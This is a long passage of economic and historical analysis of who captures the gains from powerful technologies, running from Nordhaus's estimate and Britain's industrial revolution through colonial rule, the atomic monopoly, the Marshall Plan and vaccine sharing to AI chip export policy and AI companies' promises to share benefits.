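In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators outside farming had kept about 2.2% of the surplus from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If innovators had kept most of the savings, prices would have fallen by less than costs whenever productivity rose, and profits would have grown, but profits responded very little. Nordhaus concluded that innovators captured about 7% of the benefit at first, and judged that this extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up.

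An innovation that saves $1 a year forever is worth 1/r today, where r is the rate at which we discount future money. The innovator's part starts at 7 cents and shrinks by 20% a year, so it is worth 0.07/(r + 0.20). Dividing the innovator's part by the whole gives a share of

0.07·r / (r + 0.20),

which is 2.2% if r is 9%. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

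Both the 7% and the 20% depend on competition, and an owner far ahead of everyone else might face very little competition. The table shows the same formula's results for owners who keep more of the gains at first or stay ahead for longer.

| Share kept at first | Extra profit shrinks 20% a year | Extra profit shrinks 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.2% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 16% | 41% |
| 90% | 28% | 74% |

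The 2.2% figure comes from a country where patents expire and rivals can imitate each other, so it doesn't apply to a company that no rival could catch up with.

Nordhaus's estimate also understates owners' gains. His total counts productivity growth from every source, including public science and better management that no company owned. His figure for innovators leaves out the ordinary return on their capital.

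Some inventors can make enormous fortunes even if inventors keep an average of only 2.2% of the surplus. Suppose ten inventions each create $100 billion of surplus. If nine inventors keep $0.2 billion each and the tenth has a monopoly and keeps $20.2 billion, the average is still 2.2%. Something like this happened in the British cotton industry. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) notes that Richard Arkwright became very rich from spinning machines, while Samuel Crompton, who invented a better one, died poor.

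### Britain's long wait for higher wages

Nordhaus's figure doesn't show how the other 97.8% was divided, or when people received it. In Britain's industrial revolution, workers seem to have waited a long time. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. By 1900 real wages had nearly caught up, at 2.5 times their 1780 level compared with 2.8 times for output per worker. But a person who started work in 1780 would almost certainly have died before wages began to rise quickly.

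Allen attributes the delay in wage growth to a shortage of capital, without assuming that owners became greedier or workers weaker. New technology raised the demand for factories, machines and housing. Labour could not easily replace capital, so the owners of scarce capital could earn more, and the profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing, so higher profits raised investment from 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. Once there was enough capital to match the new technology, further progress raised wages too.

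On this account, owners eventually made workers richer by reinvesting, whether or not they meant to. Population growth delayed this, because each new worker needed equipment and housing. When Allen ran his model with no population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared. But population growth can't be the whole explanation, because the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly.

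Economic historians disagree about the figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculates the rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 as 39%, using Allen's own method. Estimates of the rise in wages vary much more:

| Source of the wage estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen's revision of Feinstein | 18% |
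| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Wages grew less than a third as fast as output by Feinstein's figure, but faster than output by Clark's, with hardly any pause by 1840. Part of the problem is that many records give daily wages, and nobody knows how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf's *Unreal wages?* (2018) avoids this by using payments to workers hired for a whole year. Crafts still sees no good reason to prefer their figures or Clark's. Allen rejects Clark's price index and says that even Clark's data show a pause, though a milder one.

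Crafts raises another objection, which holds even with Allen's low wage figures. He calculates that workers' share of national income was about 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. Profits grew from 17% of income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landowners. Workers' pay kept up with the value of what they produced, but it didn't buy much more because the prices of British products such as cotton cloth were falling faster than the cost of living. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of Britain's exports fell by 44% relative to the price of its imports.

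If Crafts is right, much of the missing gain went to foreigners who bought cheap British cloth. This is Bradbury's mechanism, though the customers who benefited were often not the people who did the work. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* goes further and calls the story of stagnant wages contested at best and possibly wrong. But even Crafts finds that living standards rose slowly, by about 12% in the fifty years after 1770, though ITIF's criticism is fair if people present that figure as settled.

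National averages also don't show what happened to people whose jobs were replaced by machines. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton, and by about 1795 it took 300. The cheap yarn had to be woven, so many former spinners became hand-loom weavers, working at home. By some accounts they could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. But their average weekly wage fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, by which time even factory workers earned more.

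The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame, can't easily explain the first part of the fall in weavers' wages. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, and the number of hand-loom weavers had grown from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000. Too many people probably competed for the work, because it was easy to learn and needed little money to start. Power looms then kept wages from recovering. Factories had at least 100,000 of them by 1833, and weavers' pay had fallen to 75 pence by 1830. An earlier invention had given several hundred thousand people a good living from weaving, and they lost it within about a generation.

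### Which workers share in a company's profits

Modern American data suggest that employees who are expensive to replace do much better than the weavers, who were cheap to replace. Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2018) found in *Who Profits from Patents?* that workers received about 30 cents of each dollar of surplus that a patent brought to their company.

Innovative companies may pay their workers more for many reasons, so Kline and colleagues used tax records for companies and their workers to compare companies whose patent applications the patent office had initially allowed with those whose applications it had initially rejected. To pick out patents likely to be valuable, they predicted each application's value from what was known before the decision, using an earlier estimate of how stock prices respond to new patents. Examiners may be quicker to allow applications from better-run companies,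 but this comparison is still much better than comparing inventive companies with ordinary ones.

The workers did not share the 30 cents equally. Those who had been at the company since the year of the application got about twice as large a share of the surplus. The gains went mainly to men and to people in the top half of earners, who also became less likely to leave. Companies hired more people after getting a patent, but paid new recruits no more than before. Kline and colleagues conclude that companies shared the gains with senior workers because losing them would have been costly.

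Kline and colleagues' 30% is the workers' share of only what stayed inside the company, so it is compatible with Nordhaus's 2.2%. Suppose an invention creates $100 of surplus and the owners keep $2.20. If that is 70% of what stays in the company, the workers get another 94 cents, and almost $97 goes to customers and everybody else. The two estimates cover different companies and years, so this is only a rough illustration.

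The result supports the view that owners share the gains with people they need, and suggests that the sharing can be very selective. NBER's *Employees See Wage Gains when Small Firms Win Patents* reports this result for small firms. A large company with many people who can do the same job might share less.

### Does bargaining power decide?

Bargaining power is central to *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson's (2023) history covering a thousand years. They reject what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that workers automatically benefit when technology makes them more productive. In their view, workers share the gains only if the technology makes employers want more workers, usually by creating new tasks, and workers are strong enough to demand part of the proceeds.

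A technology can raise productivity without making workers more valuable. Suppose ten weavers produce 100 yards of cloth a day, or 10 yards each. New machines produce 300 yards a day with two people watching them, so output per worker rises to 150 yards. But a third person would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to raise wages to attract one, and eight weavers are looking for work.

When windmills spread in medieval Europe, lords and clergy took the gains because peasants were forced labourers who couldn't ask for more. In early industrial Britain, fewer than 10% of men could vote, and workers could not legally bargain together. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages improved after about 1850 because railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, and because workers gained votes and stronger unions. In twentieth-century America, electric factories made car workers more productive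 and created new jobs. Unions then won workers a share of the gains through strikes, including those of 1937.

Bargaining power probably didn't start the recovery in wages, but it may have strengthened it. By Allen's figures, real wages were already growing by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, before the 1867 reform gave many working men the vote. Parliament had relaxed the ban on unions in 1824, but didn't give them secure legal protection until 1871. From 1860 to 1900, wages grew by 1.61% a year, faster than output per worker. Allen's model can reproduce most of this pattern without unions, though that doesn't prove unions had no effect.

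In *Live Long and Prosper*, Loungani concludes from Acemoglu and Johnson's own evidence that organising workers matters more than any of their other proposals. Noahpinion, in *Book review*, complains that Acemoglu and Johnson chose some very odd examples of inventions that failed to bring shared prosperity. One example involves the German chemist Fritz Haber, who helped to develop chemical weapons but also found a way to make the ammonia for artificial fertiliser, which now helps to feed billions of people. Most of them benefited without ever bargaining with a fertiliser company, because food became cheaper and more plentiful. Acemoglu and Johnson's theory makes this easy to overlook.

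### The cotton gin and slavery

The cotton gin supports their theory better than any of the British evidence does. In 1794 Eli Whitney patented this machine, which separates cotton fibre from seeds. Cleaning cotton by hand had been so slow that the crop was barely worth growing in most of the American South. The US crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million pounds in 1821.

The cotton gin removed the bottleneck after the harvest, so planters wanted many more people to plant and pick cotton. In a free labour market, this demand would probably have raised wages. But the workers were enslaved, so it raised the prices planters paid for them instead. Planters met the demand by driving enslaved people harder and forcing hundreds of thousands of them to move to new plantations in the Deep South.

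Planters needed enslaved people more than ever and shared none of the gains with them, which is a serious problem for a simple version of the claim that owners share with people they need. The outcome depended on whether workers could refuse to work or leave, and planters used violence to make sure they couldn't. When an owner can force people to work, needing them more gives the owner a stronger reason to keep them captive.

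Whitney made little money from the gin, because planters and local mechanics copied it and he had trouble enforcing his patent. By Nordhaus's measure, the gains spread widely. Planters got rich, British mills got cheap cotton, and people around the world bought cheaper clothes. The enslaved people who picked the cotton don't seem to have benefited, though slavery might have expanded even without the gin, since British mills wanted cotton badly and somebody else could have built a similar machine. A small share for the inventor therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest goes to the people who most deserve it, or even that they end up better off than before.

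### Rulers who refused railways

Some rulers refused a technology that would have made their countries richer because they feared it would weaken their own power. According to *Named for Imperial Highnesses*, the Austrian emperor Francis I rejected the banker Salomon Rothschild's first application to build a railway because he saw the railway as a danger to absolute monarchy. Austrian police also worried that railways would make it harder to keep track of people.

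Russia's finance minister under Tsar Nicholas I, Egor Kankrin, opposed railways partly because he thought they would encourage pointless travel. Until 1842 the country had only one short line, from St Petersburg to the tsar's nearby palaces. After revolutions broke out across Europe in 1848, the government also banned new cotton mills and iron foundries in Moscow, where it feared large crowds of workers.

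In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson explain why some rulers block new technology with a model in which it makes them easier to replace. A ruler who faces strong political competition has to allow it anyway, or lose power to someone who will. A ruler whom nobody could remove has nothing to fear from it. The rulers most likely to block it are in between, secure enough to stop it but not to survive its effects. A foreign threat makes blocking riskier, because a backward country may lose a war.

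Russia fits this account fairly well. It lost the Crimean War in 1856, partly because it struggled to supply its armies, and then expanded its railways from about 1,600 kilometres in 1860 to more than 20,000 in 1880. Austria fits less well. Emperor Francis rejected Rothschild's proposed railway in 1830, but his successor, Ferdinand I, approved it in 1836. By 1842 the government had set up its own railway directorate, according to *All ways lead to Vienna*. The obstruction lasted about six years and ended with a change of emperor while the monarchy was still absolute, so it looks more like one man's caution than a policy the whole elite needed for its survival.

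These rulers were also trying to stop other people from building a technology, whereas the early owners of a powerful technology would already have it and would be deciding whether to let others use it. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, owners who feel completely safe might share it more freely than owners who fear that customers will use it against them. The same model suggests that a foreign rival would push them to develop the technology faster. It would not necessarily push them to share the proceeds, since the tsar could use a railway to move troops without letting his subjects choose the government.

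### How AI's gains have been divided so far

AI users have benefited a lot while paying little. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI, such as chatbots, had been worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, on top of what they paid. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month. The average answer was $98, and about 82 million American adults used it. The main companies' American revenue from these products was about $7 billion, and much of that went on costs. On those figures, users got more than nine-tenths of the benefit.

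However, people are bad at answering hypothetical questions about money. Someone who would demand $98 to give up a chatbot might switch to a rival for free. The companies were also spending investors' money to attract customers and could charge more later.

Investors seem to expect much larger profits. The research company Altrata counted a record 3,795 billionaires in 2025, worth a total of $15.1 trillion (Boggs, 2026, *AI boom helps fuel surge in global billionaire wealth, report says*). That is an average of about $4 billion each. Not all of this wealth came from AI, and share prices reflect expected profits that companies may never earn.

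It is therefore hard to compare billionaires' gains with consumers', and nobody has yet estimated AI's surplus well enough to know whether its owners will keep 2% or 40% of it. At a 5% discount rate, the $97 billion repeated every year forever would be worth about $1.9 trillion today. That is only slightly more than the value of Anthropic alone after its first day on the stock market, which would suggest that owners are getting far more than 2.2% of the surplus. But the $97 billion leaves out businesses, users in other countries and everything since 2024, while Anthropic's share price includes all the growth that investors expect.

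The first studies of chatbots' effect on wages found that workers received little of the gains. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in jobs such as accounting, teaching and software development. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they report that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time but had almost no effect on pay or hours. Only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers as higher earnings, though some may have enjoyed the time saved, which wouldn't appear in their pay.

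In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a less equal pattern in American payroll records. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. This resembles the evidence on patents, where companies rewarded experienced staff but gave new recruits nothing. But higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring began at about the same time, and the researchers could only partly allow for these. Both studies also cover much weaker AI systems than companies had by late 2026, so they are better evidence of how employers divide small gains than of what will happen to wages now.

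### If nobody's labour were needed

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he had changed his mind. He wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labour".

In Allen's model, Engels' pause ended and wages rose because new capital needed workers. If technology meant that capital no longer needed them, as in Trammell and Patel's account, wages would never rise. Employees would also lose the advantage that got them 30 cents of each dollar from a patent, since none of them would be expensive to replace.

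Planters enslaved people for their labour. An owner with enough robots would have no economic reason to force anyone to pick cotton. Such an owner might ignore people, but would be less likely to work them to death.

Falling prices could still help even people without wages, if they had some savings. If competition made everything 99% cheaper, $10,000 would buy as much as $1 million buys today. But many households have no savings, and an owner without competitors would not need to cut prices that far.

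Even if machines make food and clothes nearly free, housing prices might rise, because machines can't make more land in the places where people want to live. Unless the rich have less to spend, a family could still be outbid for a home by a trillionaire. CEPR, an American think tank, points out in its review of *Power and Progress* that housing is cheaper for everyone else when the rich have less money to spend on extra houses. It would prefer to achieve this by weakening the rules that make people so rich in the first place.

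## How states with a technical lead treated those without one

Dealings between states with unequal technology are the closest historical parallel to the early owners of a superintelligence dealing with everyone else. A mill owner in 1830 had to obey Parliament, and customers who disliked his prices could often buy elsewhere. A government with a large technical lead over foreigners may face neither restraint. Foreigners can't vote it out or count on its courts, and if the lead is large enough, they can't fight it either. The parallel is loose, because every leading state so far has needed soldiers and taxpayers, and most have had a rival.

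### Steamboats, quinine and rifles

By one count, Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. Historians have mostly explained this expansion by what the conquerors wanted, such as trade, converts or glory, but Headrick (2010), in *Imperialism and Technology*, focuses on the technology that made it possible. Steam gunboats could go up rivers that had stopped sailing ships, quinine protected Europeans from malaria, and better firearms made colonial wars quick and cheap. Headrick thinks this advantage was itself a motive, because people are tempted to coerce others when they can do it cheaply.

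Headrick doesn't think a technical lead forces anyone to conquer. Those who have a technology can share it, withhold it or use it against others, and nuclear powers have avoided using their bombs since 1945. A lead doesn't guarantee success either. The British lost a war in Afghanistan before the new weapons arrived, and since 1945 insurgents have defeated armies that controlled the air. A review in Connections of Headrick's work adds that rivals often copied the winning weapons.

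Some conquerors wanted people's land rather than their labour. In 1838, United States soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee to leave their land and move west. Perhaps 4,000 died. The Cherokee had treaties, and in 1832 the Supreme Court had ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory, but nobody enforced the ruling.

### One king, two countries

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personally owned the Congo from 1885 to 1908. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls his rule over both a nearly perfect natural experiment.

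Belgian workers gained the right to strike in 1873. In 1889, with King Leopold II's support, parliament banned the employment of children under twelve. Bueno de Mesquita gives Leopold a lot of credit for such reforms, perhaps too much. Belgian men won the vote in 1893 only after a general strike.

In the Congo, Leopold's state claimed nearly all the rubber forests and made people collect rubber as a tax. *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010) reports that in one company's territory, each man owed four kilos of dry rubber a fortnight. Armed guards lived in the villages and flogged, imprisoned or shot men who fell behind. Soldiers took hostages and burned villages that repeatedly missed their quotas. The soldiers also earned commissions on what they collected, according to Bueno de Mesquita, and cut off hands to prove how many supposed rebels they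 had killed.

Nobody knows how many people died. Some historians think the population fell by about half, which would mean millions of deaths. Others think the figures are too poor for any estimate and blame epidemics more than violence. Roes agrees that a firm count is impossible, but doesn't think the epidemics excuse the regime, since forced labour and hunger made them deadlier.

Bueno de Mesquita attributes the contrast to whose support Leopold needed. In Belgium he had to work with an elected parliament, while in the Congo he needed only a small number of armed men. To check that racism wasn't the real cause, Bueno de Mesquita looks at Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese dictator who took power in 1965 and also robbed and killed his subjects. Mobutu's rule shows that a ruler didn't have to be a foreigner to behave terribly there, but racism may still have made a difference, because by Bueno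 de Mesquita's own figures Mobutu killed hundreds of thousands of people and Leopold millions.

Roes warns against explaining everything by Leopold's character. The Congo state was short of money at first and had too few officials to control its agents, who earned more by extracting more. According to The New York Review of Books, nearby French, German and Portuguese colonies copied Leopold's hostage system, with equally terrible results. France had an elected parliament, but it answered to voters in France. Belgium's parliament took charge of the Congo in 1908, and *After Red Rubber* finds that violence remained part of everyday colonial rule at least until 1914.

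Missionaries and British campaigners publicised the killings, and their pressure helped to end Leopold's personal rule of the Congo. He was vulnerable to such pressure because he had won the territory partly by promising to end the slave trade there, as VoxEU recounts.

### Four years with the only atomic bomb

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons. It used two against Japan, which had none. It never threatened to bomb the Soviet Union to make it disarm, although some people favored such a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, argued for threatening war to make the Soviets accept international control of atomic energy.

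It isn't clear that such a threat would have worked. Avey (2019), in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, gives the number of American warheads at the time:

| 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 |

Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry atomic bombs, and crews could prepare only two bombs a day, so preparing all 50 would have taken almost a month. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack late that year, no crew hit its target, and half the simulated bombs landed more than three kilometres away. The Soviet Union had twice as many soldiers as the United States, and American planners thought it could overrun most of Western Europe within two to six months. The Soviet Union couldn't reach American cities, but it could deter the United States by threatening its allies.

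Conscience may have played a part too. President Truman said he prayed he would never have to order another atomic attack, though he would do it if necessary. Gentile notes that preventive war was a common idea among American planners, but they were often cryptic about it because it offended a national ideal of never striking first. There is no evidence of what Truman would have done if he had had a thousand reliable missiles and faced no Soviet army in Europe.

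The United States also offered to give up its monopoly, in an unusually serious attempt to share control of atomic technology as well as its benefits. In March 1946 a government committee published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed that a United Nations authority own all the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant. The plants would be spread over many countries, so that no single country would be left with all of them if the agreement collapsed.

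Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, changed it. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The Soviets also had to reveal their resources before the Americans gave up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could have learned Soviet secrets, then withdrawn and kept their bombs. The Soviets made the opposite demand, that the Americans destroy their bombs within three months and discuss enforcement later.

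Neither side changed its position. The Soviet Union wanted to build its own bomb, and a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted freedom from outside control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Zaidi and Dafoe think that the talks would probably have failed whatever Baruch had proposed, and that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

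The United States also had a self-interested reason to make the offer. In 1944 two of the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted that the lead would last no more than three or four years (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*). A state loses much less by giving up a monopoly that will soon end anyway than by giving up a permanent one. If the owners of a superintelligence expected to stay ahead forever, they would not have this reason to negotiate.

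American treatment of Britain is harder to explain by fear of an enemy's army. Britain had started its own bomb project before the Americans and then moved its scientists into the American one. In November 1945 Truman signed a memorandum, preserved in State Department files, that called for "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. Nine months later the McMahon Act barred the United States from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country.

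Congress was worried about Soviet spies and didn't know what Roosevelt had promised Britain during the war when it cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946. According to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later told Winston Churchill that there would have been no act if senators had seen the wartime agreement. The British felt betrayed and built their own bomb, which they tested in 1952. Cooperation resumed in 1958, less than a year after Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test (Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*). By then Britain needed American help less and could offer more in return.

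### The Marshall Plan

Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Western Europe about $13.3 billion to rebuild, roughly nine-tenths of it as grants. That was a little over 1% of American output a year, several times the share spent on foreign aid in recent decades. The recipients included West Germany, which had surrendered unconditionally three years before the aid began and could not have demanded anything.

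The United States shared technology too. It paid for European managers to tour American factories and helped firms buy modern machines. The economist Michela Giorcelli followed Italian firms that took part and found that those that had sent managers were still doing better fifteen years later, while those that got only machines gained less. The United States shared valuable knowledge, since some European companies went on to compete with the American ones they had learned from.

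Hunger was probably not the main criterion for postwar American aid, although Secretary of State George Marshall said the policy was against "hunger, poverty, desperation and chaos". India was far poorer than France and received almost nothing. In 1949 Truman proposed a separate programme to share technical knowledge with poor countries. Congress gave it well under $50 million for its first year, compared with more than $3 billion a year for Europe.

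The timing of the change in American policy towards Germany also suggests self-interest. In 1945 the United States ordered its occupation forces to do nothing to rehabilitate the German economy beyond what was needed to prevent disease and unrest. It dropped that order in July 1947, as relations with the Soviet Union broke down. Congress passed the Marshall Plan in the spring of 1948, soon after communists took power in Czechoslovakia. Germany was no stronger in 1947 than in 1945, but the United States now wanted its support against the Soviet Union.

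American aid to Western Europe was self-interested, but it still helped the people who received it. The economist Paul Marer estimated that the Soviet Union took about $14 billion out of Eastern Europe between 1945 and Stalin's death in 1953, about the same amount as the United States put into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had suffered great destruction and wanted compensation, whereas the United States had come out of the war richer. The contrast fits both the abundance view and the view that democracies treat weaker countries better than dictatorships do.

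How much Marshall Plan money helped Europe recover is disputed. The economists Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen argued in 1991 that there was too little of it to explain the recovery by itself, and that the conditions attached to it mattered more. Governments had to balance their budgets and open up trade to get the aid. Those conditions seem to have worked well, but they also gave the United States influence over how the recipients ran their economies.

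### Vaccines in 2021

In January 2021 the head of the World Health Organization, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that at least 49 richer countries had given people more than 39 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine. One of the poorest countries had given 25 doses in total. By the end of the year about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest.

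Governments had set up COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines jointly and distribute them fairly, to prevent this. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 and delivered slightly under half of that. Rich countries had signed their own contracts first, and some ordered enough to vaccinate their populations several times over. COVAX also relied heavily on an Indian manufacturer, and when a devastating wave of infections hit India in the spring, the Indian government stopped most exports until the autumn. India was responding to an emergency at home, but its restrictions reduced the supply to other poorer countries, as the rich countries' orders had.

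Two studies from 2022 estimate how many deaths wider distribution of COVID-19 vaccines would have prevented. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London calculated that about 600,000 fewer people would have died if every country had vaccinated 40% of its population by the end of 2021. Sam Moore and colleagues at the University of Warwick estimated that sharing the available doses according to need from the start would have prevented 1.3 million deaths, or 3.8 million if rich countries had also kept their restrictions for longer to make up for having fewer vaccines.

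The second study shows why early sharing was hard. A government that gave doses away in February 2021 would have had to accept more deaths at home or a longer lockdown, and its voters would have known it was responsible. That excuse weakened during the year. By the end of December, people worldwide had received about 9 billion doses, while two doses for 40% of every country's population would have taken only 6.3 billion.

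Money was not much of an obstacle either. In May 2021 the International Monetary Fund published a plan to vaccinate at least 40% of people in every country by the end of the year and 60% by mid-2022. It would have cost $50 billion, or about 0.05% of world output, which is half the 0.1% that Bostrom and colleagues hoped a very rich state would give. The Fund expected the plan to add $9 trillion to the world economy by 2025, with a large part going to rich countries, so the donors would have got their money back many times over. Governments paid for only some of the plan.

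Countries with vaccines eventually shared them, and in 2022 COVAX had more doses than recipient countries were requesting. By then the virus had infected a large part of the world, so each dose prevented fewer deaths than it would have a year earlier.

### Does the gap in power explain the harm?

cousin_it and Seth Herd disagree about what history like this means. cousin_it claims that people suffer more the more power their rulers have over them, and that other details of the ruler's situation matter little. Herd thinks most of the harm came from greed, fear and error, which a loyal superintelligence would remove.

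| | Abuse grows with the gap in power | Greed, fear and error cause abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest and the Congo | Fits well | Fits, but Leopold's greed outlasted his need for money |
| Atomic monopoly | Unclear, because the overall gap was small | Fits: fear and error both led to secrecy |
| Marshall Plan | Fits badly, since helpless West Germany received aid | Fits partly, but fear made the Americans more generous |
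| Vaccines | Fits partly, since the weak suffered neglect, not abuse | Fits early 2021 better than late 2021 |

The Congo is cousin_it's best example, and it also counts against Herd's argument. By about 1900, rubber had turned the Congo state's deficits into large surpluses. Roes found that officials in Brussels still insisted that revenue keep rising, even as they wrote rules to limit forced labour. Leopold wanted the money for expeditions to the Nile and grand buildings in Belgium. Herd can reply that a king with a budget surplus is nowhere near real abundance, and robots would remove the need for forced labour. But the Cherokee died because other people wanted their land, and a superintelligence would not create more land.

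The atomic monopoly is a weaker test of cousin_it's claim than it seems. In 1949 the United States had 170 bombs and the Soviet Union had none, but the American economy was less than three times as large and the American army was smaller. cousin_it could fairly say that the Americans behaved well because the real gap was modest. The gap with Britain was wider, and the United States treated Britain worse than it had promised, though it shut Britain out of a secret and hardly abused it. Herd can also explain this, because Congress feared spies and didn't know about the wartime agreement.

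West Germany is the clearest problem for cousin_it's view, because its treatment improved between 1945 and 1948 while it remained helpless. He might answer that the Germans had gained some power because they could now turn to the Soviets. If so, the number of parties competing for people's loyalty matters as well as the gap in power between any two of them.

In the same case, the Americans became more generous to Germany when they felt less secure, which is a problem for Herd, who expects security to make the powerful kinder. Someone with no rivals would have less reason to be cruel, but also less reason to be generous. Which effect is bigger depends on how much goodwill is left when both reasons are gone. We can't learn that from these cases, because every state in them always had rivals.

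The distribution of vaccines is evidence against the idea that good advice would fix most neglect. Rich governments had a published plan from a respected adviser that would have made them richer, but they still prioritized third doses for their own citizens over first doses for people elsewhere. A superintelligent adviser might have been more persuasive, but the governments didn't lack information. They answered to their own voters, much as Leopold had to consider the Belgians but could ignore the Congolese.

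Neither claim is right in its simple form. In all four cases, people did better when they could affect the decision, whether by voting, fighting back or joining the other side. This is close to the view that owners share with people they need. The surplus vaccines of 2022 are a partial exception, because poor countries received doses once there were plenty, without having gained any new leverage.

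### How a fairer test would work

These cases are famous, and people who write about power and AI tend to pick famous cases that suit their argument. Conquests and atomic bombs are memorable, and they give historians much more to write about than a strong state that left a weak neighbour alone for fifty years.

If we remember abuse more readily than restraint, we can greatly overestimate how often strong states abused weaker ones. Suppose they did so half the time, and we remember every case of abuse but only one in five cases of restraint. Abuse would then make up 83% of the cases we remember.

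A fair sample would select cases by the technical lead, not by the outcome. Researchers could list every pair of states in which one was, say, at least ten years ahead in an important technology, and then record whether it conquered, ignored, traded with or helped the other. The list would have to include cases in which little happened or the leading state helped. For example, the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine to the campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980, and the United States provided money and experts. The United States also lets everyone use its GPS satellites for free, although until 2000 it deliberately made the public signal less accurate.

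Researchers would also need to separate the technical lead from other differences, such as whether the stronger state was a democracy or had a rival nearby. The atomic monopoly and the Marshall Plan involved the same government and the same rival in the same few years, so they are closer to one observation than two. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise treat their own study as a single case. They suggest learning from how the people involved reasoned, because a single large shock could have changed the result.

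### Who may buy AI chips

Governments are already deciding how much of a lead in AI to share. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train and run advanced AI, so the US government can restrict other countries' access by refusing export licences.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced a limit, and China, Russia and others under arms embargoes could buy none. The rule would also have required a licence to export the most powerful closed models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect, and began bargaining with countries individually.

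The Gulf states promised large investments in the United States, and in November 2025 the US government allowed companies backed by the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each. US policy on selling chips to China changed several times. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It allowed sales again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received 25% of the revenue. A rule in January 2026 capped those sales at half the quantity sold to American customers, among other conditions.

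Supporters argue that these sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and opponents argue that they help China's army. China could also bargain with its rare earths, metals that chip and weapons makers need. In October 2025 it announced strict controls on exporting them, then suspended the controls after the two presidents met.

Countries with little money and no rare earths have had less to offer. The January 2025 rule would still have let them buy some chips, because orders of up to about 1,700 didn't count towards its limits. But many poor countries lack the money and electricity to run even that many. A country that gets chips can keep using them if the US government refuses its next order, whereas one that rents access to an American model over the internet would lose it as soon as the government cut it off.

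## What AI companies have promised to share, and what holds them to it

Companies can cut off access to their models too, so anyone who relies on AI depends partly on what its owners have promised. Some companies promised to share the benefits of AI long before those benefits were large. OpenAI first did so as a small nonprofit with no products, and by the end of 2026 it was one of the most valuable companies in the world.

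### Why early promises cost so little

Suppose a young AI company has a 1% chance of a $1 trillion windfall and promises to give away 20% of it. The promise has an expected cost of $2 billion, so even a completely selfish company would make it if the resulting goodwill among recruits, customers and regulators were worth $3 billion.

The company gets that goodwill early and pays most of the promise's cost later. Suppose breaking the promise would cost it $20 billion in lost staff, customers and reputation.

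| Chance of the windfall | Expected cost of keeping the promise | Cheaper choice for a selfish company |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 billion | Keep it |
| 10% | $20 billion | Either |
| 50% | $100 billion | Break it |
| 100% | $200 billion | Break it |

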